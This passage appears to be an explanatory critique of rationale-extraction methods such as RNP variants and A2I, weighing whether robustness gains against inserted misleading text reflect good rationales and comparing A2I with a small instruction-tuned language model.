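If a rationale leaves out irrelevant text, a predictor that receives only the rationale should be harder to mislead. Liu and colleagues cite *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, a 2022 paper by Howard Chen and colleagues, as evidence that training on extracted rationales can make a predictor more robust, because extraction removes harmful text unrelated to the task.

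However, robust predictions don't require good rationales. If someone inserts a misleading sentence into a review, the selector protects the predictor by leaving that sentence out, even if the text it selects instead isn't a genuine reason. If it selects the sentence, the predictor has less other text to weigh against it than a full-text predictor would. In the same 2022 paper, VIB and SPECTRA, two variants of RNP, were tested with BERT and had rationale F1 scores of only 20.5 and 28.6 on beer appearance, and 23.5 and 19.5 on hotel cleanliness. With rationales that poor, a gain in robustness on those datasets would need an explanation other than correct text selection.

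The attacker in the A2I experiments tests the robustness of the predictor. The robustness of the rationales is a separate matter, as the synonym test by Zheng and colleagues showed. The attacker fails more often after A2I training, but A2I trains the predictor against that same attacker, so the result doesn't show how the predictor would cope with a different one.

In 2025, Liu and colleagues also compared A2I with llama-3.1-8b-instruct, a general-purpose language model with eight billion parameters. They report that A2I's rationales are about as good as the language model's and sometimes better. That model was small even when it came out in 2024, so the result doesn't show how current models would do. A2I also guarantees that its predictor uses only the selected words, because it receives no others. A language model that reads the whole review and then marks the reasons for its answer may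 have relied on any part of the text.
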